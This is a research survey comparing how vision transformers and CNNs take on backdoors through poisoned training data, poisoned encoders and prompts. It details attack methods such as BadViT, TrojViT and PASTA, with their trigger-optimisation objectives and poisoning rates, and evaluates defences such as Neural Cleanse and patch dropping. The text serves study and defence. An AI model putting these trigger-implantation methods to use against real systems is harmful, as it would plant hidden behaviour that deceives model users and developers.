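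A low transfer rate protects a system only if an attacker can't make repeated attempts. If each image has an independent 8.2% chance of success, an attacker with 28 different images has about a 91% chance that at least one works.

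## Does poisoned training data implant backdoors more easily in vision transformers?

When an attacker poisons training data, the victim trains the backdoor into their own model, so the attacker does not need an image that transfers between networks. In one ImageNet comparison, plain ViTs learned backdoors more easily than CNNs, but the researchers retrained only the last layer of each network. The gap was small in studies that poisoned more data and trained the whole network, and one faint trigger worked well on CNNs but poorly on ViTs.

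### Three ways to poison an image

Suppose an attacker wants a model to label mountain bikes as iPods whenever a small coloured square is in the picture. In the BadNets attack, the attacker pastes the square onto photographs of mountain bikes and labels them "iPod". Anyone who looks through the images labelled "iPod" can easily spot the attack, because some of them show bicycles with squares on them.

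After the hidden-trigger attack described earlier, the same person would see only correctly labelled iPods, but the network's features for these images resemble its features for a bicycle with the square. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) describes this attack as an adaptation of feature collision, an older attack aimed at individual test images. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) gives the example of a picture that an expert would label a fish but whose features represent a dog.

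As before, *f* gives the network's features, *z* is the poisoned iPod image and *x*<sub>trig</sub> is the bicycle with the square. The last layer computes the score of each class *c* from these features alone, using a weight vector *w<sub>c</sub>* and a constant *b<sub>c</sub>*. If the features of the two images almost coincide, their scores do too:

$$w_c\cdot f(z)+b_c\;\approx\;w_c\cdot f(x_{\text{trig}})+b_c$$

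Training that raises the "iPod" score of *z* therefore also raises that score for the bicycle with the square. *Silent Killer* (2023) notes that feature collision is ineffective when the victim trains a model from scratch.

With WaNet, the images labeled "iPod" again include bicycles, but the bicycle images have a slight warp instead of a visible mark, as if printed on a stretched rubber sheet. To use the backdoor, the attacker has to warp the whole image, which a sticker on an object cannot do. WaNet also adds triggered images that keep their true labels. In *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a version in which these images equaled 20% of the dataset.

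### 600 poisoned images and a frozen network

Subramanya and colleagues ran all three attacks on seven ImageNet models. They used ten pairs of source and target classes, with 600 poisoned images for each pair. They trained only the final layer, for ten epochs, and froze the rest of the network, called the backbone. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in per cent, averaged over the ten pairs.

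| Model | BadNets | Hidden trigger | WaNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaiT (transformer) | 68.7 | 81.6 | 29.3 | 59.9 |
| ViT-Base (transformer) | 69.6 | 61.4 | 41.8 | 57.6 |
| VGG16 (CNN) | 63.0 | 55.0 | 12.8 | 43.6 |
| ResNet18 (CNN) | 56.2 | 41.8 | 26.0 | 41.3 |
| PatchConv (CNN with attention at the end) | 46.2 | 38.4 | 35.4 | 40.0 |
| ResNet50 (CNN) | 52.4 | 34.8 | 32.2 | 39.8 |
| ResMLP (no attention or ordinary convolution) | 27.0 | 23.2 | 27.8 | 26.0 |

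The paper's abstract calls ViT the least robust architecture, although CaiT, a deeper transformer with extra attention layers for the class token, was slightly more vulnerable on average. CaiT was the model most vulnerable to the hidden trigger, but it was less vulnerable to WaNet than ResNet50 was.

ImageNet has 50 validation images per class, so each figure for a single attack rests on about 500 images. The margin of error is roughly four percentage points either way, or more if attacks on images from the same pair tend to succeed or fail together. The seven-point gap between ViT-Base and VGG16 under BadNets could be partly due to chance, but the 27-point gap between ViT-Base and ResNet50 under the hidden trigger is much harder to explain that way.

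The poisoning caused the errors, not the square covering part of the object. *Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformers* (Subramanya, Saha and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the study, reports an attack success rate of 0% for all the clean models.

### Attention replaced by fixed weights

The seven models differ in size, pretraining and augmentation as well as architecture. To isolate the role of attention, Subramanya and colleagues replaced the self-attention in ViT-Small with the layer that ResMLP uses to mix information between patches. This layer is a small network (an MLP) that, once trained, uses the same mixing weights for every image. They changed nothing else and trained both versions from scratch on ImageNet before attacking them.

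| ViT-Small | Clean accuracy | BadNets | Hidden trigger | WaNet | Average ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With self-attention | 78.2 | 69.0 | 56.2 | 27.4 | 50.9 |
| With MLP layer | 72.7 | 54.4 | 37.4 | 20.4 | 37.4 |

The average attack success rate fell by 13.5 percentage points, and clean accuracy fell by 5.5 points. The researchers suggest that a few tokens containing the trigger can dominate the features when attention weights depend on the image, but not when the mixing weights are fixed. Gu, Tresp and Qin's results for adversarial patches fit this explanation, since MLP-Mixer, which also has no attention, was about as robust to the patches as a ResNet.

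Poorer features might explain some of the drop, since the modified network is less accurate. But accuracy does not predict the ASR well across the seven models. For example, PatchConv is more accurate than ViT-Base but has a much lower average ASR. The modified ViT-Small's ASR is still well above ResMLP's 26.0%, so attention can't be the only difference that affects the ASR.

### What freezing the backbone limits

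When only the last layer is open to training, the poison cannot teach the network to detect the trigger. It can only make use of whatever effect the trigger already has on the features. Let Δ be the change in the features when the attacker adds the trigger to an image *x*. With *s* as the source class and *t* as the target class, the target outscores the source if

$$(w_t-w_s)\cdot\big(f(x)+\Delta\big)+b_t-b_s>0$$

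Freezing the backbone fixes both *f*(*x*) and Δ, so the poisoned data can change only the weights *w* and the constants *b*. If Δ is small, the last layer needs large weights to detect it, and these would also disrupt the classification of clean images. The ASRs in the first table therefore partly measure how strongly a clean network reacts to a coloured square or a slight warp.

Freezing probably puts WaNet at a disadvantage, because ordinary training does little to make a network sensitive to a mild warp. No frozen model exceeded 41.8% under WaNet, and the frozen ResNet-18 reached 26.0%. In Zhu and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 that learned all its weights from the poisoned data reached 95.8%. The datasets and the amount of poison also differ, so freezing may not account for the whole gap.

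Transformers can also learn WaNet when all their layers are trained, but it takes longer. Karayalçin and colleagues fine-tuned DeiT-S and Swin-S on data with a 10% poisoning rate. They used five epochs for BadNets and 20 for WaNet to get a high enough attack success rate (ASR). They also looked for the trigger inside backdoored ViTs by adding a fixed vector to all the tokens of a clean image. Adding the vector in the earliest layers activated the backdoor for fixed patterns such as the BadNets square, but it worked less well for triggers such as WaNet, whose pixel changes vary from image to image.

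Freezing has the opposite effect on the hidden-trigger attack because it preserves the planned collision. CaiT's 81.6% is therefore close to a best case for that attack. The setting is realistic, since training only the last layer is a common way to adapt a public model to a new task. However, the ranking may not hold for models trained in full.

### One image in ten

Yuan and colleagues compared two small DeiT models with two ResNets, fine-tuning each for one epoch with 10% of the training images poisoned. One trigger was a white square of 16 by 16 pixels, which either filled one image patch exactly or lay across the corner where four patches meet. The other was a picture of Hello Kitty blended over the whole image. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in per cent.

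| Model | Square, one patch | Square, across four patches | Blend, 2% | Blend, 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-T | 96.3 | 91.1 | 21.2 | 91.5 |
| DeiT-S | 96.3 | 94.0 | 21.6 | 94.8 |
| ResNet-18 | 91.5 | 92.4 | 94.8 | 99.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 94.1 | 94.6 | 94.7 | 99.9 |

With the square inside one patch, DeiT-S was only about two points more vulnerable than ResNet-50. Moving the square out of alignment with the patch grid made ResNet-50 the more vulnerable model. The ResNets, which have no patch grid, were slightly more vulnerable to the square in its second position.

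The blended trigger produced a far larger difference, in the transformers' favour. A 2% blend moves each colour value by at most 0.02 × 255 ≈ 5 steps towards the Hello Kitty picture, and a 4% blend by about 10. Yuan and colleagues used these faint blends only in training and always tested with a 20% blend, or up to 51 steps, so the ASR measures how often a model trained on a faint overlay responds to a much stronger one. DeiT-S had an ASR of 21.6% after training with the 2% blend, 73 points below ResNet-50, and 94.8% after training with the 4% blend, five points below.

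Clean accuracy fell from 69.1% to 58.7% for ResNet-18 and from 76.1% to 69.2% for ResNet-50 when they learned the 2% blend, while DeiT-S lost less than a point. The overlay was so faint that the ResNets may have also assigned some clean images to the target class. A buyer who knew what accuracy to expect could have noticed the drop, so the ResNets' high ASR is less useful to an attacker than it looks.

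Yuan and colleagues conclude that ViTs are more sensitive than CNNs to triggers that fill an image patch and more robust to blended ones. Their results for the 2% blend support the claim about blended triggers better than their results for the square support the claim about patch-filling triggers. Training also lasted only one epoch, and DeiT might have learned the 2% blend with more.

### Why 600 images can work and 12,800 can fail

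The two studies seem to contradict each other on how much poison a transformer needs. Subramanya and colleagues reached 69.6% on ViT-Base with 600 BadNets images. When Yuan and colleagues lowered the poisoning rate for a white square on DeiT-T, the ASR was still 94.2% at 2% but only 0.02% at 1%, which is about 12,800 images. (An optimised trigger still worked at a rate of 0.2%.)

The overall poisoning rate doesn't show how the poisoned images are distributed across classes. Subramanya and colleagues took all 600 of theirs from one source class, bicycles, which had about 1,300 images, so the training data contained roughly one triggered bicycle for every two ordinary ones. Yuan and colleagues drew theirs from every class except the target. At a rate of 1%, each class supplied only about 13 triggered images, or one for every 100 clean ones, and the trigger had to work on all of these classes.

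Other differences helped the smaller attack. Its 30 by 30 pixel trigger had 3.5 times the area of the white square, and training lasted ten epochs instead of one. The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, was 100 times as high, although rates are hard to compare when the optimisers differ.

More recent work also finds that low poisoning rates often fail on ViTs. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained models on ImageNet data poisoned with BadNets. A rate of 1% did not implant the backdoor in ViT-T/16 or ViT-S/16, so they raised it to 10%. Karayalçin and colleagues studied published ViT-B/16 models trained on smaller datasets. They report that attacks generally fail at rates below 1%, and that some reach only 40 to 70% ASR at 1%. None of this shows that ViTs need more poison than CNNs, because the studies did not run the same low-rate attack on both.

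Clean-label attacks need to poison a larger share of the target class. When Zhu and colleagues tested one on CIFAR-10, altering 10% of the images in that class gave an attack success rate of only 1.78%, so they poisoned half of the class instead. This suggests that the hidden trigger succeeded with 600 images partly because the backbone was frozen.

### Near-equal results on street scenes

*Poisoning the Pixels* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) found almost no difference between the model families under heavy poisoning. The study attacked segmentation models, which assign a class to every pixel, using street scenes from the BDD100K driving dataset. The researchers poisoned 20% of the training images and changed the labels of selected pixels, for instance from "car" to "road". The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of targeted pixels that the model assigns to the attacker's class.

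| Model | Car to road | Average of four attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Swin-T (transformer) | 94.9 | 95.1 |
| ConvNeXt-T (CNN) | 94.3 | 94.8 |
| PSPNet (CNN) | 93.3 | 93.8 |
| ViT-B (transformer) | 92.5 | 93.3 |
| DeepLabV3 (CNN) | 91.0 | 92.8 |
| DeiT-S (transformer) | 90.4 | 92.2 |

The six averages are within three points of one another, and transformers have both the highest and the lowest. The victim class mattered far more. The attack made ConvNeXt-T label 94.3% of car pixels as road but only 1.4% of train pixels, because the dataset contains few trains.

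Zhang and colleagues attribute the slightly lower figures for ViT-B and DeiT-S to attention across the whole image, which they think can weaken the signal of a small trigger. Subramanya and colleagues think the opposite, that attention lets a small trigger dominate. The experiment that replaced attention in ViT-Small supports their view for models with frozen backbones, whereas Zhang and colleagues ran no comparable test. They also chose the trigger's shape, size and strength using CNNs and reused those settings for the transformers, which alone could explain a gap of one or two points.

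When nearly every attack succeeds, as in Doan and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, the attack success rate doesn't show which architecture is more vulnerable. Differences are easier to see when few training examples are poisoned, the trigger is faint or most of the network is frozen. Under those conditions, the architectures' ranking depends on the trigger.

### Poisoned encoders

Many vision systems now start from a pretrained encoder, a network that turns images into features for other models to use. Developers often train encoders without class labels, using images alone (self-supervised learning) or, as with CLIP, matching images with their captions. *BackdoorIDS* (2026) points out that training on images from across the internet gives attackers more opportunities to insert poisoned data.

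*DEFUSE* (2026) distinguishes an attacker who slips images into the unlabelled training set from one who controls the whole training process and publishes the encoder. According to *The Platonic Defense* (2026), Carlini and Terzis first showed that poisoned data could plant a backdoor through contrastive learning, the training method CLIP uses. Later attacks poisoned unlabelled images, and one called BadEncoder changed the encoder's weights directly.

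Poisoning unlabelled images is difficult because the attacker has no false label to attach. *Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking* (2026) tested two such attacks on CIFAR-10, with a poisoning rate of 1% and "truck" as the target class. SSL-Backdoor reached an attack success rate of 13% to 39%, depending on the training method. PoisonedEncoder did no better than chance (about 10% with ten classes). This attack relies on the target class being absent from the training images, so that the encoder links the class only with the trigger. CIFAR-10 already contained thousands of clean truck images, which interfered with that link.

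Implanting a backdoor in CLIP takes far less poisoned data, probably because the attacker can write a false caption instead of a false label. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) cites Carlini and Terzis's finding that poisoning 0.01% of the training data is enough to implant a backdoor with a 16 by 16 pixel trigger in a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 encoder. That is 300 image-caption pairs in a set of three million.

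ViT encoders are also vulnerable to poisoning. *Backdooring CLIP through Concept Confusion* (2025) uses visual concepts, such as an engine or a headlight, as triggers, and reports an ASR of 100% on four ViT versions of CLIP. In its CIFAR-10 tests, the rate stayed close to 100% even when only 0.1% of the data (about 50 images) was poisoned. This attack differs too much from the one on the ResNet-50 encoder for the two results to show which architecture is easier to poison.

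A backdoor in a pretrained model can survive when someone adapts the model to another task. Gu and colleagues showed this with a CNN in 2017, when they retrained their backdoored classifier for US traffic signs to recognize Swedish ones. The new classifier's accuracy dropped by 25% on average when the trigger was present.

Liu and Zhang (2025) found in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* that encoders for vision-language models carry the same risk. They tampered with a self-supervised encoder so that models built on it would describe images containing a trigger as the attacker chose, and succeeded more than 99% of the time. The attacker needs control of the encoder, but developers who build on it can inherit the backdoor without using any poisoned data of their own.

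## How do backdoor attacks exploit self-attention?

Researchers have designed several backdoor attacks specifically for ViTs, most of which use a trigger that draws the model's attention. This makes a backdoor easier to implant with little poisoned data, but it also makes the trigger stand out in the model's attention maps. Some later attacks therefore leave attention almost unchanged, and they still succeed on nearly every image.

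### A trigger optimised for attention

BadViT, the attack that Yuan and colleagues propose, has two stages. The attacker first computes the trigger on a clean model without changing the model's weights. For a trigger *t* that fills image patch *k*, the aim is

$$\max_{t}\;\sum_{l}\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j}a^{(l)}_{k,j}$$

Here *a* is the attention that patch *k* receives from patch *j* in layer *l*, and *K* is the number of patches (196). The attacker optimises a single trigger over the whole training set so that it attracts attention in any image, whereas Patch-Fool needs a new patch for each one.

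The loss uses the logarithm of the attention, which avoids the flat part of the softmax. When the patch's score *s* rises for one query, its share *a* of the attention barely changes at first, but the logarithmic loss changes at the rate

$$\frac{d(-\log a)}{ds}=-(1-a)$$

At an equal share of 0.5%, this is about −0.995, so the attacker gets a useful gradient from the first step.

In the second stage, the attacker pastes the trigger on 10% of the training images and labels them "bullfrog", and the model trains on the result for one epoch with the ordinary loss. The attack success rate (ASR) was 100% on three sizes of DeiT and three of LeViT, a faster transformer that uses elements of CNNs. Clean accuracy fell by less than one percentage point on the DeiT models and by 1.2 to 1.5 points on the LeViT models. Before this training, the models labelled at most 0.02% of triggered images "bullfrog",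 because the trigger only attracts attention until training on the poisoned data links it to the target class.

The optimised trigger matters most when the attacker can poison few images. At a poisoning rate of 1%, the plain white square had failed on DeiT-T, but the optimised trigger still reached a 100% success rate. However, Yuan and colleagues did not compare it with an equally strong pattern computed without the attention objective, so part of the gain may come from the trigger's high contrast.

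A backdoor trigger can be much smaller than an image patch. A 4-by-4-pixel trigger, covering a sixteenth of the patch's area, still reached an attack success rate of 99.87%. Adversarial patches lose much of their effect when they are smaller than a token because the attacker has to work with the model's existing weights, whereas a backdoor attacker can train the model to respond to the trigger.

The trigger can also be faint. When a model was trained on a trigger with its strength limited to 4/255, the attack success rate (ASR) was 98.05%. That model also responded to a stronger trigger (64/255) on 99.70% of images, but a model trained on the stronger trigger responded to the faint one on only 0.14%.

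Yuan and colleagues also tried a clean-label version of their attack, in which the poisoned images keep their correct labels. They computed a trigger on ImageNet, added it to 10% of the target class in CIFAR-10, and fine-tuned a DeiT-T on that dataset. The ASR reached 95.71%. Zhu and colleagues' clean-label attack almost entirely failed with the same share of a CIFAR-10 class, although the set-ups differ in other ways.

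### Backdoors added to a finished model

BadViT requires some of the model's original training data. DBIA, the attack by Lv and colleagues, uses unrelated images. According to Gong and colleagues, the attacker computes a trigger from the transformer's attention and implants the backdoor with a poisoned substitute dataset. Unrelated images probably suffice because a trigger attracts attention through the model's query and key weights, which are the same for every image.

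When Liu and colleagues tested DBIA on ImageNet, it had an attack success rate of 100% but lowered accuracy on clean images from 77.34% to 74.33%. Its trigger is a conspicuous square of 48 by 48 pixels, the area of nine image patches.

TrojViT, by Zheng and colleagues, changes far less of the model. The attacker ranks image patches by importance to the model, then computes a trigger that attracts attention and favours the target class. The more effective the trigger is by itself, the fewer weights the attacker has to change. A further step reduces the changes to a small number of bit flips in memory. Liu and colleagues measured an ASR of 99.68% for TrojViT on ImageNet, with no loss of clean accuracy.

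### Backdoors in prompts

In Yang and colleagues' attack, the cloud provider trains the switch token *S*, which turns the backdoor on, together with 50 ordinary prompt tokens *P* and a faint trigger that covers the whole image.

The training loss has three parts. The clean loss, without the switch token, rewards correct labels on both ordinary and triggered images. The backdoor loss, with the switch token attached, rewards correct labels on ordinary images and the target label on triggered ones. The last part limits the switch token's effect on a clean image *x*:

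$$\|F(P,x)-F(P,S,x)\|_2$$

where *F* gives the features that the classifier receives.

On VTAB-1k, a collection of small image classification tasks, the ASR averaged 97.90% with the switch token attached. Without it, the model classified triggered images about as accurately as clean ones, so even a customer who knew the exact trigger would find nothing wrong. In a ViT, every other token can attend to the switch token from the first layer on. But the ASR also exceeded 96% on ConvNeXt, a CNN, so the attack does not depend on self-attention.

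A prompt can also consist of images. Some ViTs learn to fill in masked parts of pictures and can then infer a task from an example. Given a noisy photograph, its clean version and a second noisy photograph, such a model cleans the second. Abad, Picek and colleagues (2024), in *Context is the Key*, implanted backdoors that activate when the second photograph contains a trigger.

One version of the attack affects a single task and leaves the others intact, while the other affects any task, including tasks absent from the training data. Poisoning 121 of 191,000 samples (0.06%) was enough to implant a backdoor. Performance on the targeted task fell by up to 89.90%, and the best attempt to remove the backdoor still left a drop of 73.46%.

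### How the trigger reaches the class token

A trigger can exploit self-attention without attracting unusual attention. Karayalçin and colleagues traced ordinary triggers, such as BadNets and WaNet, through backdoored ViT-B/16 models. At each layer, they subtracted the model's internal values for a clean image from those for its triggered version, then averaged the differences over many images. This average is a direction *r* that represents the trigger at that layer.

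They then added the class token's part of this direction to clean images. Adding it in the early layers had almost no effect, but the ASR rose sharply over two or three later layers. For one subtle trigger, SSBA, the rise began around the fifth or sixth of the 12 layers on all three datasets. Only attention moves information between tokens, so it must have carried the trigger's signal to the class token by then.

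To test whether the backdoor depends on this direction, they removed it from the weight matrices that write to the tokens:

$$W_{\text{new}}=W-rr^{\top}W$$

With *r* scaled to length 1, the changed matrices can no longer add anything along *r*. Across 33 models, the average attack success rate fell from 97.7% to 6.7%, while clean accuracy fell by less than one point. Only a blended-trigger attack on CIFAR-100 still worked. The experiment requires knowing the trigger, so it explains the mechanism but is not a practical defence.

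### Triggers that leave attention almost unchanged

An attention map shows how much attention each image patch receives. BadViT's trigger appears on it as a bright spot, which a defender can find and cover. *Attention-Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformers* (Wang, Wang and Jing, 2025) proposes placing the trigger where the model's attention is already highest.

In each image, the attacker finds the 24 patches with the most attention and adds the same faint pattern to each patch, changing no colour value by more than 4/255. The loss rewards predicting the target label and has no attention term. Training alternates between updating the trigger and updating the model on successive small batches of images, so each can adapt to the other.

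The table gives their results for DeiT-Base on ImageNet. All values are in per cent except those in the last column, which are the changes in attention summed over all image patches and averaged over images. The BadViT row is for its faint version.

| Attack | Clean accuracy | ASR | Change in attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 81.80 | – | – |
| BadNets | 80.42 | 96.03 | 0.091 |
| WaNet | 80.33 | 93.84 | 0.011 |
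| DBIA | 80.65 | 97.38 | 0.503 |
| TrojViT | 81.22 | 98.98 | 0.399 |
| BadViT | 81.04 | 99.76 | 0.417 |
| Wang and colleagues | 81.54 | 99.97 | 0.078 |

The new attack had the highest ASR and changed attention far less than DBIA, TrojViT or BadViT. But a BadNets square changed attention only slightly more than the new attack did, and WaNet changed it less. The improvement over BadViT may therefore come mainly from dropping the attention objective rather than from the choice of patches. With the pattern on only four patches, the ASR was still 99.76% and the change in attention fell to 0.047.

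The patches that receive the most attention differ between images, so the attacker has to run the model on each image before adding the trigger. This is feasible for a digital upload but not for a printed sticker.

The idea of putting a trigger on an influential region was used against CNNs before ViTs. In 2022, Gong and colleagues used maps of pixel importance to choose the shape and position of triggers for CNNs, and they later extended the method to ViTs.

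*MEGATRON* (Gong, Tian and colleagues, 2024), by some of the same researchers, hides the poisoned training images instead of the change in attention. It assumes an attacker who supplies training images but cannot set their labels and does not know the architecture of the victim's model. The attacker computes the trigger on their own ViT using two losses. The latent loss makes the last attention layer's output for triggered images resemble its output for the target class. The attention diffusion loss increases the importance of the area around the trigger and reduces the importance of other areas, which draws the model's attention to the trigger.

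The attacker then divides the trigger into eight parts. Each triggered image shows one part at 50% opacity and the rest at 10%, which people can hardly see. Finally, as in the hidden-trigger attack, the attacker creates correctly labelled images whose features match those of triggered images.

Megatron had an attack success rate (ASR) of about 96% on each of four datasets, compared with 78 to 87% for the original hidden-trigger attack. Most of the gain over a random trigger came from the latent loss, which raised the ASR from 42–52% to 89–93%. The attention diffusion loss added about five points on average. When the victim used ViT-Small or CaiT instead of the default DeiT, the ASR was 79 to 92%.

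This attacker may need a lot of data. On CIFAR-10, the ASR was 77.93% at a poisoning rate of 2% and 94.46% at 10%. The paper defines the rate as a share of all training images, so 10% of CIFAR-10 would be 5,000 images, as many as the target class contains.

### One faint trigger for every position

Most triggers have to appear where they appeared in training. Liu and colleagues found that ViTs can be less strict. They fine-tuned a pretrained ViT on ImageNet images with a faint trigger in the centre, then tested it in each of the 196 image patches. The ASR averaged 79.76% over all positions. They call this the trigger radiating effect (TRE) and measure it as

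$$\text{TRE}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\text{ASR}_i$$

where ASR<sub>*i*</sub> is the success rate with the trigger in position *i*. Stronger triggers had a larger effect. With an ℓ2 norm of 0.5 the average was 67.01%, and with a norm of 4 it was 98.89%. The training position mattered too, since a faint trigger learned in the top left corner worked well only in the same row and column.

The patch embedding offers a partial explanation, although the paper does not test it. With *E* as the embedding matrix and *p<sub>i</sub>* as the position vector, adding the trigger *t* to image patch *x<sub>i</sub>* turns its token into

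$$E(x_i+t)+p_i=(Ex_i+p_i)+Et$$

The trigger contributes the same vector, *Et*, in every patch. The model may learn to respond to this vector alone or only in combination with certain position vectors. Patches in the same row or column have similar position vectors, which would fit the result for the corner trigger.

Training with the trigger in more than one position strengthens the effect. When each poisoned image had the trigger in one of two interior patches, the average rose by about ten points. With two opposite corners, it was only 68.82%. PASTA, the attack that Liu and colleagues built on these findings, uses five interior patches and the four corners. Because the corners help less, the attacker chooses each interior patch with a probability of 1/6 and each corner with a probability of 1/24.

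The attacker also wants the trigger to be faint and to leave the attention maps unchanged. These aims conflict with a strong radiating effect, and the best trigger depends on the model's current weights. PASTA therefore alternates between two optimisation problems, one for the trigger *t* and one for the weights θ:

$$\min_t\; L_{\text{bd}}+\alpha_1L_{\text{attn}}+\alpha_2L_{\text{vis}}$$

$$\min_\theta\; L_{\text{clean}}+L_{\text{bd}}+\alpha_1L_{\text{attn}}$$

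The backdoor loss *L*<sub>bd</sub> rewards the target label on triggered images, and *L*<sub>clean</sub> rewards correct labels on clean ones. The other terms penalise changes to the attention map and the image. In each of 20 rounds, the attacker trains the trigger for three epochs and the model for five, so neither changes much before the other adapts.

The attack success rate, averaged over every position, ranged from 97.70% to 99.99% on four datasets, with a mean of 99.13%. On the full ImageNet task, clean accuracy fell from 77.34% to 73.38%, which a careful buyer might notice.

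BadViT's trigger already worked everywhere. In the same tests, it averaged 99.92% over all positions, although the attacker had trained it in only one. PASTA's main advance is that its trigger is hard to see. On ImageNet, the trigger's ℓ2 norm was about 90 times smaller than BadViT's.

### A small CNN against a pretrained ViT

Liu and colleagues attribute the radiating effect to self-attention because a CNN in their main comparison did not show it. However, the two tests differed in much more than architecture. An appendix adds a ResNet-18, which is a closer but still unequal comparison.

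| | Small CNN | ViT | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Three convolutional and two dense layers | Pretrained transformer | Pretrained CNN |
| Images | CIFAR-10, 32 by 32 pixels | ImageNet, 224 by 224 pixels | ImageNet |
| Trigger size | 3 by 3 pixels | 16 by 16 pixels | 3 by 3 or 9 by 9 pixels |
| Position in training | Top left or centre | Top left or centre | Top left |
| Step between test positions | 1 pixel | 16 pixels | 1 pixel |
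| Average ASR | About 10% | 79.76% or 99.30% from the centre | 5.04% or 7.52% |

The higher ViT figure is for a strong trigger that replaces the pixels of the image patch, and the lower one is for a faint trigger added to the existing pixels.

The step size favours the ViT because its trigger moved by exactly one image patch at a time, so it always filled a whole token and produced the same vector *Et*. A one-pixel shift would have changed that vector, and in Gu, Tresp and Qin's tests such a shift made finished adversarial patches almost useless. The small CNN was tested on every one-pixel shift, and its dense layers can tie a feature to a particular position in the image.

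The ResNet-18 test removes the difference in dataset and pretraining. But the larger of its triggers had less than a third of the area of the ViT's, and the attacker placed it only in the top left corner during training, where a faint trigger also had limited reach in the ViT.

Architecture alone also can't easily explain the results for different triggers on ViTs. A BadNets trigger that filled one image patch averaged 1.17% over all positions on ImageNet, and 11 to 15% on the other three datasets. These models had self-attention too, so the trigger's pattern, strength or training position must also matter. To isolate the effect of architecture, researchers would have to train a CNN and a ViT on the same images with the same trigger, then move the trigger by the same distances in both, including to positions that don't line up with the ViT's patch grid.

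## Can a backdoor in a vision transformer be found and removed?

A defender who knows the trigger can remove most backdoors from a ViT with little loss of accuracy. If the defender doesn't know the trigger, defences made for ViTs catch only some kinds of backdoor, and many defences made for CNNs fail on ViTs or damage the model. Attackers can get past the two main ViT defences by putting the trigger in several places at once.

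### Defences built around CNN channels

Each filter in a CNN produces a channel, a map of where the filter's pattern occurs in the image. Many defences assume that a backdoor depends on a small number of channels. Fine-pruning, for example, removes channels in the last convolutional layer that stay nearly inactive on clean images, because they may respond only to the trigger.

A plain ViT's tokens carry information from layer to layer as long vectors, and Karayalçin and colleagues point out that a feature need not match any single entry of these vectors. Three of the 16 defences in *BackdoorBench* (ANP, EP and BNP) also need batch normalisation layers, which rescale each channel using statistics from many images. A standard ViT instead normalises each token separately.

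Karayalçin and colleagues cite the benchmark's CIFAR-100 results as evidence that defences work much worse on ViTs than on CNNs. With no attack, ViT-B/16 was the more accurate model on CIFAR-100, with a clean accuracy of 84.59% compared with 70.97% for the benchmark's version of ResNet-18.

Liu and colleagues adapted ANP to ViTs by pruning the small networks that process each token, and tested it on a ViT-Tiny containing their PASTA backdoor. Removing 10% of the neurons cut clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 27.6%, while the attack success rate fell by only 10.6%. Removing 20% eliminated the backdoor but cut clean accuracy to 10%, which is chance for ten classes. The team was testing the defense against its own attack, and a more careful adaptation might do less damage.

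Neural Cleanse looks for a backdoor's trigger. For each class, it searches for the smallest pattern that makes the model assign other images to that class. If one class needs a much smaller pattern than the rest, it is probably the target of a backdoor. An anomaly index measures how far that pattern's size is from the median, and a value above 2 is treated as a warning.

In *We must protect the Transformers*, Raj, Roy and colleagues tried Neural Cleanse on backdoored traffic sign classifiers. It identified the right target class in two CNNs and in two models that mix attention with convolution, but the wrong one in ViT and DeiT. In the ViT, the two competing trigger patterns were almost the same size (0.81 and 0.819). On CIFAR-10, the anomaly index was only 1.71 for ViT and 1.31 for DeiT. The researchers suggest searching for triggers patch by patch instead of pixel by pixel.

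Neural Cleanse can detect some backdoors in ViTs. When Liu and colleagues ran it on ViT-Tiny, its anomaly index reached 7.05 for BadNets and 6.13 for BadViT, but stayed below 2 for WaNet, DBIA, TrojViT and PASTA.

In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) compared 15 defences on ViT-B/16 and three CNNs. On CIFAR-100, the defence Trap and Replace lowered the average attack success rate to about 7% on one of the CNNs, DenseNet-121, but only to about 51% on ViT-B/16. On ImageNet, nearly every defence either left the backdoor working or badly reduced accuracy on clean images, on the CNNs as well as the ViT.

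The exception was Meta-Sift, which screens the data before training. It kept the ASR at or below 1% on ImageNet, with clean accuracy of roughly 66 to 80% on all four models. On CIFAR-100, however, its average clean accuracy was only 9 to 13%. Abad and colleagues used each defence's default settings, so their results probably understate what some of the defences can do.

### Dropping and shuffling patches

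Doan and colleagues based their defence on how removing or shuffling image patches affects objects and triggers differently. An object usually covers many patches, so a ViT can often recognise it with some of them missing, but a small square trigger disappears when its patch is removed. Shuffling the patches makes the object hard to recognise, while a trigger blended over the whole image still works.

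The defender divides an image into a grid, for example 8 by 8 cells, and makes *T* copies with random cells dropped and another *T* with the cells shuffled. For the dropped copies, the number of changed predictions is

$$n_{\text{drop}}=\#\{\,t\le T:\ f(x_t)\neq f(x)\,\}$$

Here *x* is the image, *x<sub>t</sub>* is its *t*-th copy with cells dropped, *f* gives the predicted class, and # counts the copies that meet the condition. *n*<sub>shuffle</sub> is the same count for shuffled copies. The defender flags an image if *n*<sub>drop</sub> is unusually high, which suggests a patch trigger, or if *n*<sub>shuffle</sub> is unusually low, which suggests a blended trigger. The defender needs fewer than 1,000 clean images to set these limits, which are the 90th percentile of *n*<sub>drop</sub> and the 10th percentile of *n*<sub>shuffle</sub>.

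The table shows, in per cent, how well this worked on a ViT. ReFool is an attack whose trigger looks like a reflection over the image.

| Dataset | BadNets images caught | Clean images passed | ReFool images caught | Clean images passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.1 | 99.5 | 90.0 | 83.2 |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 94.9 | 98.8 | 84.1 | 95.6 |
| TinyImageNet | 95.8 | 64.8 | 90.9 | 87.7 |

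Against BadNets on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, the defence rejected about 35% of clean images, too many for most uses. It was less reliable on CNNs. On a ResNet-18, it caught only 12% of ReFool images from TinyImageNet.

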